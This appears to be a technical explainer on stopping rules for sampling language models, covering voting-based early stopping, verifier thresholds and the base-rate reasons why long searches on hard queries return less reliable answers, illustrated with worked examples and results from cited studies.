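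BARS has two modes that calculate the margin of uncertainty differently. In certified mode, the margin is wide enough to hold at every check at once, and Liu and colleagues prove limits on how often the rule returns the wrong majority. But with a gap of 0.4, the rule can't stop before roughly 1,600 to 2,000 samples, and with a gap of 0.2 it needs more than 20,000. In practical mode, the margin is two standard errors at the current sample size, and there is no guarantee. In simulations with a budget of 200 samples, practical mode stopped early on 97% of queries with a gap of 0.4, using 39 samples on average. At a gap of 0.05 it refused most queries, but 19% to 37% of the answers it gave were not the most common one.

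Liu and colleagues then tested practical mode with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 80 questions each from GSM8K and MATH, with a budget of 16 samples per question. The table compares it with fixed votes and with early-stopping self-consistency using windows of three. Accuracy covers only answered questions, but the sample averages also include refused ones.

| Rule | GSM8K: answered | Accuracy | Samples | MATH: answered | Accuracy | Samples |
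|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vote of 8 | 100% | 88.8% | 8.0 | 100% | 70.0% | 8.0 |
| Fixed vote of 16 | 100% | 88.8% | 16.0 | 100% | 73.8% | 16.0 |
| Early stopping, window of 3 | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS, practical mode | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

BARS refused 15 GSM8K questions and 40 MATH questions. According to the abstract, the model can't solve the refused MATH questions, but the 16-sample vote was right on 26 of the 40. It was also right on 10 of the 15 refused GSM8K questions.

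BARS refused to answer 14 of the 21 MATH questions that the full vote got wrong, but it also withheld 26 correct answers. Refusing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With only 80 questions per dataset, the confidence intervals for BARS and the fixed votes overlap, so the gain in accuracy isn't statistically established.

The same experiment also tested the martingale majority certificate, a certified rule from earlier work. It used 15.8 of the 16 samples on both datasets, so with its guarantee, the rule saved almost no samples at a budget this small.

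### When the most common answer is wrong

BARS gave wrong answers to 7 of the 40 MATH questions it answered. No stopping rule based on agreement can prevent such errors, because even the strictest rule tests only for the model's most common answer, which can be wrong.

If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 70% of the time, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but Adaptive-Consistency returns the right answer less than 2% of the time. In 24% of runs, the first four samples are all wrong, which is enough to end sampling. More than half of all runs stop on the wrong answer within 12 samples. Whenever the rule stops early, its calculated confidence is at least 95%.

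Now suppose that the answer the model gives with 70% probability is correct. The votes arrive in the same pattern, and the rule stops after the same number of samples with the same confidence. The vote counts therefore can't show whether the majority answer is right. A stricter threshold would only increase confidence about which answer is most common.

The early-stopping results include a real example from Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people may have flipped it. Llama-2 was right on only 59% of these questions, yet sampling stopped after 15 samples on average. If the model had guessed evenly between the two answers on every question, sampling in windows of five would have taken about 32 samples. Llama-2 must often have repeated the same answer, even though it did little better than chance.

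As in the shopping problem, more samples make these cases worse. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) took votes over as many as 1,000 GPT-3.5 answers to each of 500 fact-checking questions. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, with or without a language model filtering the answers before the vote. On one claim, the model chose the correct verdict 34% of the time and a wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote always returned the wrong one. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but the effect follows from the arithmetic of voting and applies to any model that gives a wrong answer more often than the right one on some questions.

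The size of the effect depends on the mix of questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. One sample gives 67% accuracy, and a majority vote of five gives 71%. With larger votes, accuracy falls towards 60%, because the majority is eventually right on every question in the first group and wrong on every question in the second.

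An adaptive rule distributes its samples badly here. It stops early on the first kind of question, where the gap is 0.7, and keeps sampling on the second, where the gap is 0.2 and every extra pair of votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* warns that if the correct answer leads on most of the questions used to tune a system, larger budgets can look better on average while harming results on a smaller group of questions.

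Early stopping, like self-consistency, assumes that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Recent evidence suggests this is less true when models reason before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected about 75,000 samples on five benchmarks from the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with open-ended answers, the models also produced only 43–65% as many distinct answers with reasoning on as with it off. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it was for the models used in the early results, at least when the choice is between a right answer and a popular wrong one.

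Weighting each vote by the model's confidence doesn't fix the problem. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain vote after statistical correction. In some cases, a high probability for an answer predicted that it was correct when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on.

Confidence can still reduce the compute that voting needs. The method in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) stops sampling based on confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, it used 23% less compute than Adaptive-Consistency and scored one point higher. With a smaller Llama model on GSM8K, it used 34% less but scored 0.7 points lower.

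A more promising idea is to check whether two different ways of solving the problem agree. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) alternate between answers that the model reasons out in words and answers that it computes by writing a program. Reasoning in words tends to produce arithmetic errors, while programs tend to set up the problem incorrectly, so a match is less likely to be a shared mistake. The system can stop at the first match, and 78.6% of tasks needed only two samples.

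Their measure of reliability is lenient, though, because it counts an answer as "safe" if it is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong. They estimate that an answer on which both methods agree is safe at least 99% of the time. By that estimate, stopping early loses almost no accuracy compared with the full vote, but the estimate doesn't cover how often the two methods agree on a wrong answer.

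### Voting has no scorer to exploit

A vote ranks answers by how often they appear, with no external scorer that could overrate a rare one. A stopping rule that relies on a verifier is more vulnerable to overrating, because one wrong answer with a high enough score can end the search.

Voting shifts the distribution of returned answers away from that of a single sample, but the shift is limited. If the model's most common answer has a probability of 0.7, a vote that always returns it shifts the distribution by ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. More samples can't shift it further, whereas the selection pressure from best-of-N keeps growing with N.

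Rules based on agreement therefore avoid the danger of using the most samples to search for a scorer's mistakes, but they are still vulnerable to the model's own mistakes. On an unfamiliar query, the model may give scattered answers, in which case the rule keeps sampling and BARS would probably refuse. The model may also repeat one mistake consistently, in which case the rule stops with high confidence after a few samples, even though this is where a second check would have helped most.

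### When the provider is paid for each sample

A provider running a stopping rule may also have a financial reason to keep sampling. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a provider that takes a vote over several samples earns more by drawing more of them. A customer might ask the provider to commit to a published stopping rule and hand over every answer in order, then check that the rule required each sample.

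Qiu and colleagues show that this check isn't enough, because a dishonest provider can draw more samples than required and still report a sequence that appears to follow the rule exactly. The extra answers are genuine model outputs, but the customer overpays.

They simulated this with Adaptive-Consistency, using stored answers from three small open models. On GSM8K, the typical query had no extra samples. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the median was three to five extra samples, but the mean was between 70 and 101 because a few queries had hundreds or thousands. Customers are most exposed to inflated bills when the vote is close, because a long sequence of samples is plausible when two answers are nearly tied.

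The simulation allowed up to 5,000 extra samples per query, and an ordinary cap of 40 would prevent the largest overcharges. Even with that cap, auditing a single query helps little. Qiu and colleagues gave the auditor the most powerful statistical test available, set to accuse an honest provider at most 10% of the time, and the simulated provider could still overcharge without triggering it. Evading an auditor who combines evidence from many queries would be harder. For open-weight models, secure hardware or cryptographic proofs could show that the provider ran the rule as promised. The study shows that this kind of overcharging is possible but gives no evidence that any company does it.

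## When can sampling stop because a verifier is confident?

A verifier can score the very first answer, while voting needs several. The usual stopping rule is to draw and score candidates one at a time and return the first whose score reaches a threshold. Sampling also stops if the number of candidates reaches a cap.

If a verifier only accepts or rejects, stopping at the first acceptance loses no accuracy. On the shopping problem, the earlier verifier accepts 26% of samples, so this rule draws about four samples on average. The accepted answer is right 69% of the time, the same as a random pick from the accepted candidates in a batch of 100. If the verifier gives graded scores, stopping early can miss a higher-scoring candidate. Qiu and colleagues mention more elaborate rules that account for this using the spread of scores so far or the expected value of another sample.

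A threshold also limits optimization pressure. If a share a of the model's samples would pass, returning one that passes applies ln(1/a) nats of pressure, whatever the cap. A fixed threshold therefore applies more pressure on queries where fewer samples pass. The pressure is 1.3 nats on the shopping problem and 4.6 nats on a query where one sample in a hundred passes.

### What to return at the cap

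If no candidate passes, the system can abstain, as in the selection method Iyengar analyses, or return the highest-scoring candidate so far, as in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026).

The choice of what to return when no answer passes the verifier's threshold hardly matters on easy queries, because this rarely happens. Suppose 60% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones pass a strict threshold, and sampling stops at the first pass or after 16 samples. On a query with a solve rate of 80%, fewer than one run in 30,000 ends without a pass. On a query with a solve rate of 2%, 70% of runs do, and only 12% of those contain a right answer. Even if the scorer ranked the 16 candidates perfectly, returning the best one in those runs would give the user a wrong answer 88% of the time.

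Benchmarks tend to hide this cost. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, and under that convention returning a doubtful answer can only help.

### Using the model's own confidence

The verifier that needs the least compute is the model itself. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, which takes about as much compute as generating ten more tokens.

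The model's raw probabilities are unreliable, so it is first trained to give better ones. It generates several responses to each training question, and the confidence scores of responses that reach the same answer are added together. Each answer's share of the total confidence becomes the target, which the model learns to predict from a single response. This training needs no labelled answers, but the target therefore measures agreement between responses, not correctness. If the model repeats a mistake across responses, training raises its confidence in that mistake, so this verifier shares the main weakness of voting.

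For Llama-3.1-8B, training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13.7 to 3.8 points on GSM8K and from 12.6 to 8.6 points on MathQA, a dataset outside the training mix. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still had a gap of 40 points on GSM8K.

Huang and colleagues then compared stopping rules on three models and three datasets, using an average of 16 samples per question. Early stopping beat best-of-N in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 16.8 points. The largest gain came with the DeepSeek model on an object-counting task, where best-of-N was worse than no selection. The model's most confident answer was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a single response. Against a plain vote, which is a stronger baseline, early stopping ranged from 0.4 points worse to 2.6 points better.

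Even those gains may not come from stopping early. In eight of the nine cases, early stopping has exactly the same reported accuracy as a vote weighted by confidence. Two rules that choose answers so differently should rarely tie. Perhaps many questions never reached the threshold and were decided by a weighted vote instead. At small budgets, best-of-N did better than early stopping, because the threshold had to be low to keep the average number of samples down, and the rule then stopped before a better answer appeared.

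### Using a separately trained verifier

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to compare two solutions, explain what is wrong with them and rate each from 0 to 10. The system samples two candidates and samples more only if this verifier judges both wrong. This can catch errors that voting would miss because both candidates give the same wrong answer.

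The system was more accurate than self-consistency at small caps and about as accurate at larger ones. It used between a third as many tokens and about the same number. With Qwen3-32B generating the solutions, it reached 77% accuracy on the 2025 AIME using 75% of the tokens. That competition has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

When Garg and colleagues moved to a harder mix of problems during training, the ratings clustered around 5, the midpoint of the scale. They let the verifier reason at greater length and removed the most difficult problems. The finished verifier was therefore trained less on the hard queries for which a retry rule draws the most samples.

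Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, builds a verifier from a model that generates reasoning from a question and its answer. The verifier scores each candidate by how likely the candidate's reasoning is, given the answer it reached. Korman tested it with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and up to 32 samples. The table compares three ways to stop: at the first answer the verifier scores above a threshold, when one answer has a large enough lead in votes, or at the first answer with short enough reasoning.

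| Average samples | Countdown: verifier | Vote lead | Short reasoning | GSM8K: verifier | Vote lead | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| About 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 69.8% |
| About 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 86.9% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 69.9% |

In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target. With four samples, the verifier scored 21 points higher than a vote over 32 samples, but a calculator can check Countdown answers, so the task doesn't need a learned verifier. GSM8K is a better guide to how useful one is, and there the verifier's lead over voting shrank from five points at two samples to less than one point at four.

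These figures cover only questions on which the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, so they leave out questions the model never solved. On the GSM8K questions, the verifier chose a right answer 93% of the time when right answers were in the majority and 38% of the time when they were not.

### Weighing the next sample against its cost

In these tests the threshold came from tuning, but it can also be derived using a result from economics. In the late 1970s, Martin Weitzman studied what is now called the Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps only the best reward found. The searcher knows the distribution of rewards but not what any particular box holds.

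When all the boxes are alike, as with repeated samples from one model, the best rule is a single threshold τ. It is the value at which the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost c:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

where v is the reward from the next draw. The searcher stops as soon as the best reward so far reaches τ. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the search takes ten draws on average. At a cost of 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the average to five. The amount already spent makes no difference.

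*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this rule to best-of-N. The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown, so the method estimates it from the samples drawn so far. It uses a deliberately high estimate of τ so that it stops late rather than early when it has few samples. Because reward models score different prompts on different scales, the method rates each answer against the estimated 99th percentile of scores for that prompt.

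In tests on 200 prompts with four open models and two reward models, the stopping method matched the quality of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer samples, saving the most at the strictest quality targets. For most cost settings, its answer outscored that of best-of-N in more than 54% of comparisons at equal average budgets.

The test measures quality with the same reward model used to choose the answers, so it has the same limitation as Damani and colleagues' chat experiment. The target is also relative to each prompt. If every answer to a prompt is poor, the method stops once it finds one of the best of them, and the score provides no signal to abstain.

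### Ranking with a cheap score and checking with an expensive one

Sometimes a reliable check exists but takes too much compute to run on every candidate, such as a long test suite for a program. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) combines such a check with a reward score that takes little compute. The system uses compute to generate and score each candidate, uses additional compute for each one it checks, and stops only when a candidate passes.

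If the system knew how scores relate to the chance of passing, the best policy would again be a threshold. Let h be a candidate's chance of passing, given its score. The system should check the candidate only if h is above τ, where

(cost of a check) × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × (cost of a candidate)

Suppose generating a candidate uses 1 unit of budget and checking it uses 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score. High scorers pass the check half the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. Then τ is 0.25, so the system checks only the high scorers and uses 40 units on average to solve the query. Checking every candidate would use about 116.

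A real system doesn't know these probabilities, so Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds. Each round adds new candidates to a pool, ranks the pool by score and checks the top few. If none passes, the next round gets about twice the budget. The scores don't have to be calibrated because the algorithm uses them only to rank candidates.

The algorithm's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the ideal policy on any solvable query, if a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. This factor is far too large for planning a budget, but it doesn't grow with the query's difficulty. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that without any assumption linking scores to correctness, no algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor when checking a candidate costs much more than generating one.

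In the experiments, a check used ten times as much of the budget as generating a candidate. The algorithm used about three times the smallest budget possible in hindsight on HMMT, a mathematics competition, and about four times on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The smallest fixed budget that solved every problem was 2.5 times what the algorithm used on mathematics and 5.1 times on programming according to the results table, or 2.9 and 5.5 times according to the introduction. A fixed budget equal to what the algorithm used succeeded in 74% of mathematics trials and 88% of programming trials.

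This design handles an imperfect reward model better than threshold stopping does. The reward model decides only the order in which answers are checked, so an overrated wrong answer wastes a check but doesn't reach the user, as long as the check is sound. The checks in these experiments were sound because they compared answers with the published ones or ran the hidden tests that define success.

The results cover only problems for which at least one sample had the right answer. On HMMT, with 512 samples per problem, this excluded 33 of the 60 problems. On a problem the model can't solve, the algorithm would keep doubling its budget until it reached an outside limit.

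### Giving up as well as stopping

If the solve rate is known, a failure doesn't change the next sample's chance of success, so sampling is either worth continuing until it succeeds or not worth starting. When the solve rate is unknown, failures are evidence that it is low.

Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being right on half of all queries and no chance on the other half, and a perfect checker accepts only right answers. After ten failures, the chance that a query is solvable has fallen from 50% to under 3%. The next sample's chance of success is then below the earlier threshold of 0.01, so it is no longer worth drawing. A rule that stops only on success, with a cap of 64 samples, would draw another 54 on every unsolvable query, and unsolvable queries would take 95% of all samples. Stopping after ten failures avoids those extra samples but misses about 3% of the solvable queries.

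An imperfect verifier can also stop sampling on an unsolvable query, but only by accepting a wrong answer. The later the verifier accepts an answer, the more likely that answer is to be wrong.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Compute When Worth It*) uses two thresholds to decide when to stop a single chain of reasoning, rather than a series of samples. After each chunk of reasoning, the system measures the model's confidence in the answer it would give at that point. It stops and answers if confidence reaches the upper threshold, and gives up if confidence is below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the chain uses more tokens, because a fixed one would catch only chains whose confidence drops and miss those whose confidence grows too slowly.

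The user sets limits on two kinds of error: confident wrong answers and giving up on questions that more reasoning would have solved. The method then uses validation questions with known answers to choose thresholds, adding a safety margin because a bad threshold can look good by chance on a small validation set. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME questions, using 50 for validation and repeating the split 40 times. On the remaining questions, errors often exceeded the limits without the margin but generally stayed within them with it.

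How much the lower threshold helps depends on the mix of questions. When solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones three to one, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the savings. When at least half were unsolvable, many chains never reached the upper threshold and used the whole budget. Adding the lower threshold in that case gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

The limit on confident errors is a share of all questions, including those on which the system gives up. With a limit of 5%, a system that answers a quarter of its questions could be wrong on a fifth of its answers. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) instead defines the error rate as the share of questions that full reasoning would get right and early stopping gets wrong. Capping that share limits how much accuracy early stopping can lose, but it ignores questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

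Wang and colleagues leave parallel chains to future work, so we can't infer from their savings what two thresholds would save when a system draws separate samples. BARS applies a similar idea to voting and refuses when a vote is too close.

### When the mix of queries changes

A threshold of 0.9 implies 90% accuracy only if answers that score 0.9 are right nine times in ten. This must also hold for the answers the stopping rule returns, which are more likely than other answers to have scores that are too high. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* measures calibration after selection and reports that its scores remain well calibrated.

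Precision measured over a pool of samples can be misleading even if the verifier's error rates never change. Suppose half the queries have a solve rate of 90% and the other half 10%, and the verifier again accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Over all samples, 90% of the accepted answers are right. But most of those come from easy queries, and a stopping rule returns only one answer per query. If it samples until something passes, its answers are right 99% of the time on the easy queries and 50% on the hard ones, or 74% overall. If hard queries then grow to 80% of the traffic, accuracy falls to 60%, even though the threshold and the verifier haven't changed.

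Wang and colleagues tested their thresholds on questions unlike those used to set them. Moving from short problems to long ones mainly hurt the lower threshold, whose schedule depends on how long reasoning usually takes. When they calibrated on mathematics and tested on science questions, or the reverse, the thresholds with the safety margin still kept errors below the limit, although the formal guarantee doesn't cover such a change. It may have helped that the limit applies to confident errors as a share of all questions. The model reaches the upper threshold less often on harder questions, so that share can remain small even if a larger share of the answers is wrong.

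Another approach is to keep adjusting the thresholds while the system is in use. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), each verifier has one threshold for accepting answers and another for rejecting them. The system sends answers that score in between to an oracle, a trusted source of correct labels, and uses the labels to move the thresholds. It also sends the oracle some of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or rejected, because checking only the uncertain ones would never reveal wrong answers that scored high enough to be accepted.

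## Why can a longer search on a hard query return a less reliable answer?

A rule that samples until a verifier accepts an answer searches longest on queries where correct answers are rarest. The answer it returns on those queries is less likely to be correct, even if the verifier is equally accurate on every query. The reasons are base rates, what a run of rejections implies about the query, and optimization pressure. The numbers below are worked examples calculated from formulas, except those attributed to a named study.

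### When right answers are rare

Let a be the probability that a sample is right and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong. With a solve rate of p, a true accept rate of τ and a false accept rate of f,

a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

A system that stops at the first acceptance returns a right answer on its third draw if the verifier rejects two samples and then accepts a right one. That has probability (1 − s)² × a. Adding up the same product for every draw as far as a cap of N gives the success formula that Iyengar proves:

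S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision, which is the maximum probability of success for that query. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of N samples. The formula also holds when the answer is picked at random from the accepted candidates, which is the case Iyengar analyses.

In this example, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the system returns a right answer, a wrong answer or nothing.

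| Solve rate | Precision | Average draws, no cap | Cap of 16: right / wrong / none | Cap of 64: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.1 | 95% / 5% / 0% | 95% / 5% / 0% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 7.4 | 60% / 30% / 10% | 67% / 33% / 0% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 17 | 10% / 52% / 38% | 15% / 83% / 2% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. On the hardest query, raising the cap from 16 to 64 makes 36% of runs return an answer where they had returned none, and 85% of those new answers are wrong. A solve rate of 1% is plausible. Brown and colleagues found problems on which at most 1% of samples were correct, and compared the verifier's job to finding a needle in a haystack.

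*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same relation in odds. When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right go up by a factor of τ/f, which is 18 for this verifier. On the easiest query the odds go from 1:1 to 18:1, and on the hardest they go from 1:99 to 18:99. To reach 18:1 on the hardest query as well, the verifier would need a τ/f 99 times as large, which it could get by cutting its false accept rate from 5% to 0.05%.

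False acceptances do little damage when the budget is small. Iyengar proves that they can lower the success rate by at most N × f, compared with a verifier that never makes them. On the hardest query, a search with four samples would return a right answer 3.6% of the time with that ideal verifier and 3.3% with the real one. With 64 samples, the figures are 44% and 15%. A trial with a few samples per query can therefore make a verifier look much better than it will be with a large cap.

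A low solve rate makes the search longer and the answer less reliable, because it reduces both the acceptance rate, s, and the precision, a/s. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that each acceptance takes an average of 1/s attempts. The longer search does not itself lower the precision. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that with a fixed check and independent attempts, the error rate among accepted answers is the same for any cap on attempts.

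Raising the cap on samples per query lowers reliability across a mix of queries, because the additional answers come mostly from hard queries, where they are more often wrong. If half the queries have a solve rate of 0.5 and half have 0.01, raising the cap from 16 to 64 increases the share of queries that get a right answer from 52% to 55%, but the share of returned answers that are right falls from 64% to 55%.

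A system that returns its last candidate when it reaches the cap does even worse. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* points out that this changes how often the system is right but not how much compute the search uses. On the hardest query with a cap of 16, the system would return a rejected candidate in 38% of runs, and about 1 in 940 of those candidates would be right.

### What a run of rejections implies

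A real system doesn't know the solve rate, and each rejection is evidence that it is low. Suppose every solve rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The probability that an answer is right, if the verifier accepts it after k rejections, is then

∫ a(p)(1 − s(p))^k dp ÷ ∫ s(p)(1 − s(p))^k dp

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The factor (1 − s)^k is the probability of k rejections in a row, and it gives low solve rates more weight as k grows. For the verifier above, the result is close to 20/(k + 21).

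| Rejections so far | Expected solve rate | Next acceptance is right | The same, if strictness varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 9% | 65% | 73% |
| 30 | 3.5% | 39% | 67% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 17% | 50% |

An acceptance on the 31st draw looks the same as one on the first, but it is 39% reliable instead of 95%. Under this starting assumption, about 6% of queries reach ten rejections and fewer than 1% reach thirty.

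In the last column, the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers on half the queries and 9% on the other half, still averaging 5%. Thirty rejections now suggest that the query is hard, but they also make it 93% likely that the verifier is being strict on this query. An answer that a strict verifier accepts is more likely to be correct, so reliability falls more slowly. This only helps if strictness is unrelated to difficulty. If the verifier is lenient on hard queries, it will tend to accept a wrong answer before many rejections accumulate.

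Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in real code. They used the original unit tests for HumanEval, a collection of Python programming problems, as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs against a much larger set of tests. False positives became more common as the number of attempts grew, even though the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. They attribute this to the mix of problems, most of which are either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where wrong programs are more likely to pass.

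Their theoretical model has two types of problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of problems are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. Under their updating formula, a single rejection lowers the probability that the problem is easy from 58% to 17%. A program accepted on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being correct, compared with 58% on the second, 42% on the third and 38% on the fourth. The decline is much faster than in the uniform example because Llama so rarely fails on an easy problem.

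False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### How far selection moves the answer

Base rates and rejections would affect the answer's reliability even if the verifier's mistakes were random, while optimization pressure affects it when the scorer consistently rewards the wrong features.

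Rank all the answers a model might give by score, and let u be the share that score below a particular one. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any u, while the best of N samples falls at u with density N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives the KL divergence:

log N − (N − 1)/N nats

Researchers often quoted this formula as the exact distance that best-of-N moves a model's output distribution. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, always returning the better one moves the distribution by log 2, or 0.69 nats. More samples cannot move it further, but the formula's value keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024)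 gives the same upper bound and similar ones for other measures of distance.

The formula is nearly exact if every complete response is improbable, as long responses usually are. Beirami and colleagues' bound limits the error with 64 samples to 0.08 nats if no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000 and the scorer never gives two responses the same score.

For a test that accepts or rejects answers, the pressure is log(1/s), where s is the acceptance rate. The same formula applies to a score threshold, and *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) derives it. For the three queries in the first table, the pressure is 0.74, 2.0 and 2.8 nats. The formula assumes that the test always gives the same verdict on the same answer. A verifier whose verdicts are partly random applies less pressure because it accepts some answers by chance.

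Adaptive allocation moves the pressure from easy queries to hard ones. The table compares 16 samples for every query with a plan that gives 4 samples to the easiest 80% and 64 to the hardest 20%. Both plans average 16 samples per query. The last column is for a case where one sample in a thousand is a wrong answer that the scorer ranks above everything else.

| Plan | Samples | Pressure, at most | Chance of drawing such an answer |
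|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, all queries | 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.6% |
| Adaptive, easiest 80% | 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.4% |
| Adaptive, hardest 20% | 64 | 3.17 nats | 6.2% |

Average pressure is lower under the adaptive plan, at 1.14 nats, because pressure grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The average chance of drawing the overrated answer is about 1.6% under both plans, so a developer who monitored only average pressure might wrongly conclude that the adaptive plan is safer. The adaptive plan moves most of that risk onto the hard queries, where it is about four times as high as under equal allocation.

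### When the highest score wins

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate, so the ceiling a/s doesn't apply to it. For continuous scores, Iyengar shows that the winner is right with probability

N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

where Y is the score of a right candidate and H(Y) is the share of all candidates that score below it. Each of the N candidates is right with probability p, and it wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. As N grows, success approaches the share of right answers among candidates at the very top of the scale, if that share settles down to a limit.

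A scorer that looks mediocre on average can therefore be excellent at picking a right answer from many samples, and one that looks good on average can be poor at it. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and right answers score slightly higher on average. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to right answers, so the chance of picking a right answer approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, at any solve rate above zero. If the scores of wrong answers have a wider spread, the highest scores belong to wrong answers, and the chance of picking a right one eventually falls towards zero.

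A hypothetical scorer gives each answer a low, middle or top score. It gives 80% of right answers the middle score and the rest the low score. It gives 98.8% of wrong answers the low score, 1% the middle score and 0.2% the top score, which is higher than any right answer gets. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a right answer with this scorer.

| Solve rate | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
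|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 97% | 93% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 68% | 80% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 11% | 27% | 27% |

With enough samples, success falls to zero in every row, because only wrong answers get the top score. But the decline begins after about 12 samples on the easiest query and about 130 on the hardest. On the hard query, more samples also improve the chance of finding a right answer at all, and for a long time this outweighs the growing risk of drawing a wrong answer that gets the top score. This is consistent with Snell and colleagues' finding that stronger search hurt on easy questions and helped on harder ones.

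Giving the hardest query 64 samples is therefore worthwhile if the aim is to return as many right answers as possible. But even with 64 samples, best-of-N returns a wrong answer to that query 73% of the time, and it cannot abstain.

Iyengar compared two ways of choosing among Llama-3.1-70B's answers: taking the one with the highest score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, or choosing among those that language-model judges accepted. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among accepted answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge call per candidate.

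The top of the score distribution is also hard to estimate, because few samples land there. Iyengar tried to forecast best-of-16 success from six attempts per problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The forecast was about 5 points too high when it used the observed tails, and about 7 points too low when normal curves replaced them.

### What the argument assumes

The formulas assume that the samples for a query are independent draws with a constant solve rate. This assumption fails if the system shows the model its rejected attempts or the verifier's reasons for rejecting them. Later attempts may then be better than earlier ones, so a long search would be less reason to doubt the answer. They may also get better at satisfying the verifier without being right, which would make the final acceptance even weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Iyengar adds that near-duplicate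 answers violate the assumption and could bias forecasts, especially at large N.

The first table also assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same on every query. If the verifier becomes stricter as queries get harder, precision still falls unless τ/f rises as fast as the odds of a right answer fall, which in the example means by a factor of 99. If it becomes more lenient, precision on hard queries is lower than the table shows. The verifier may accept some wrong answers to a query more often than others, but this doesn't affect precision in a single check, because the formula uses only the average false accept rate.

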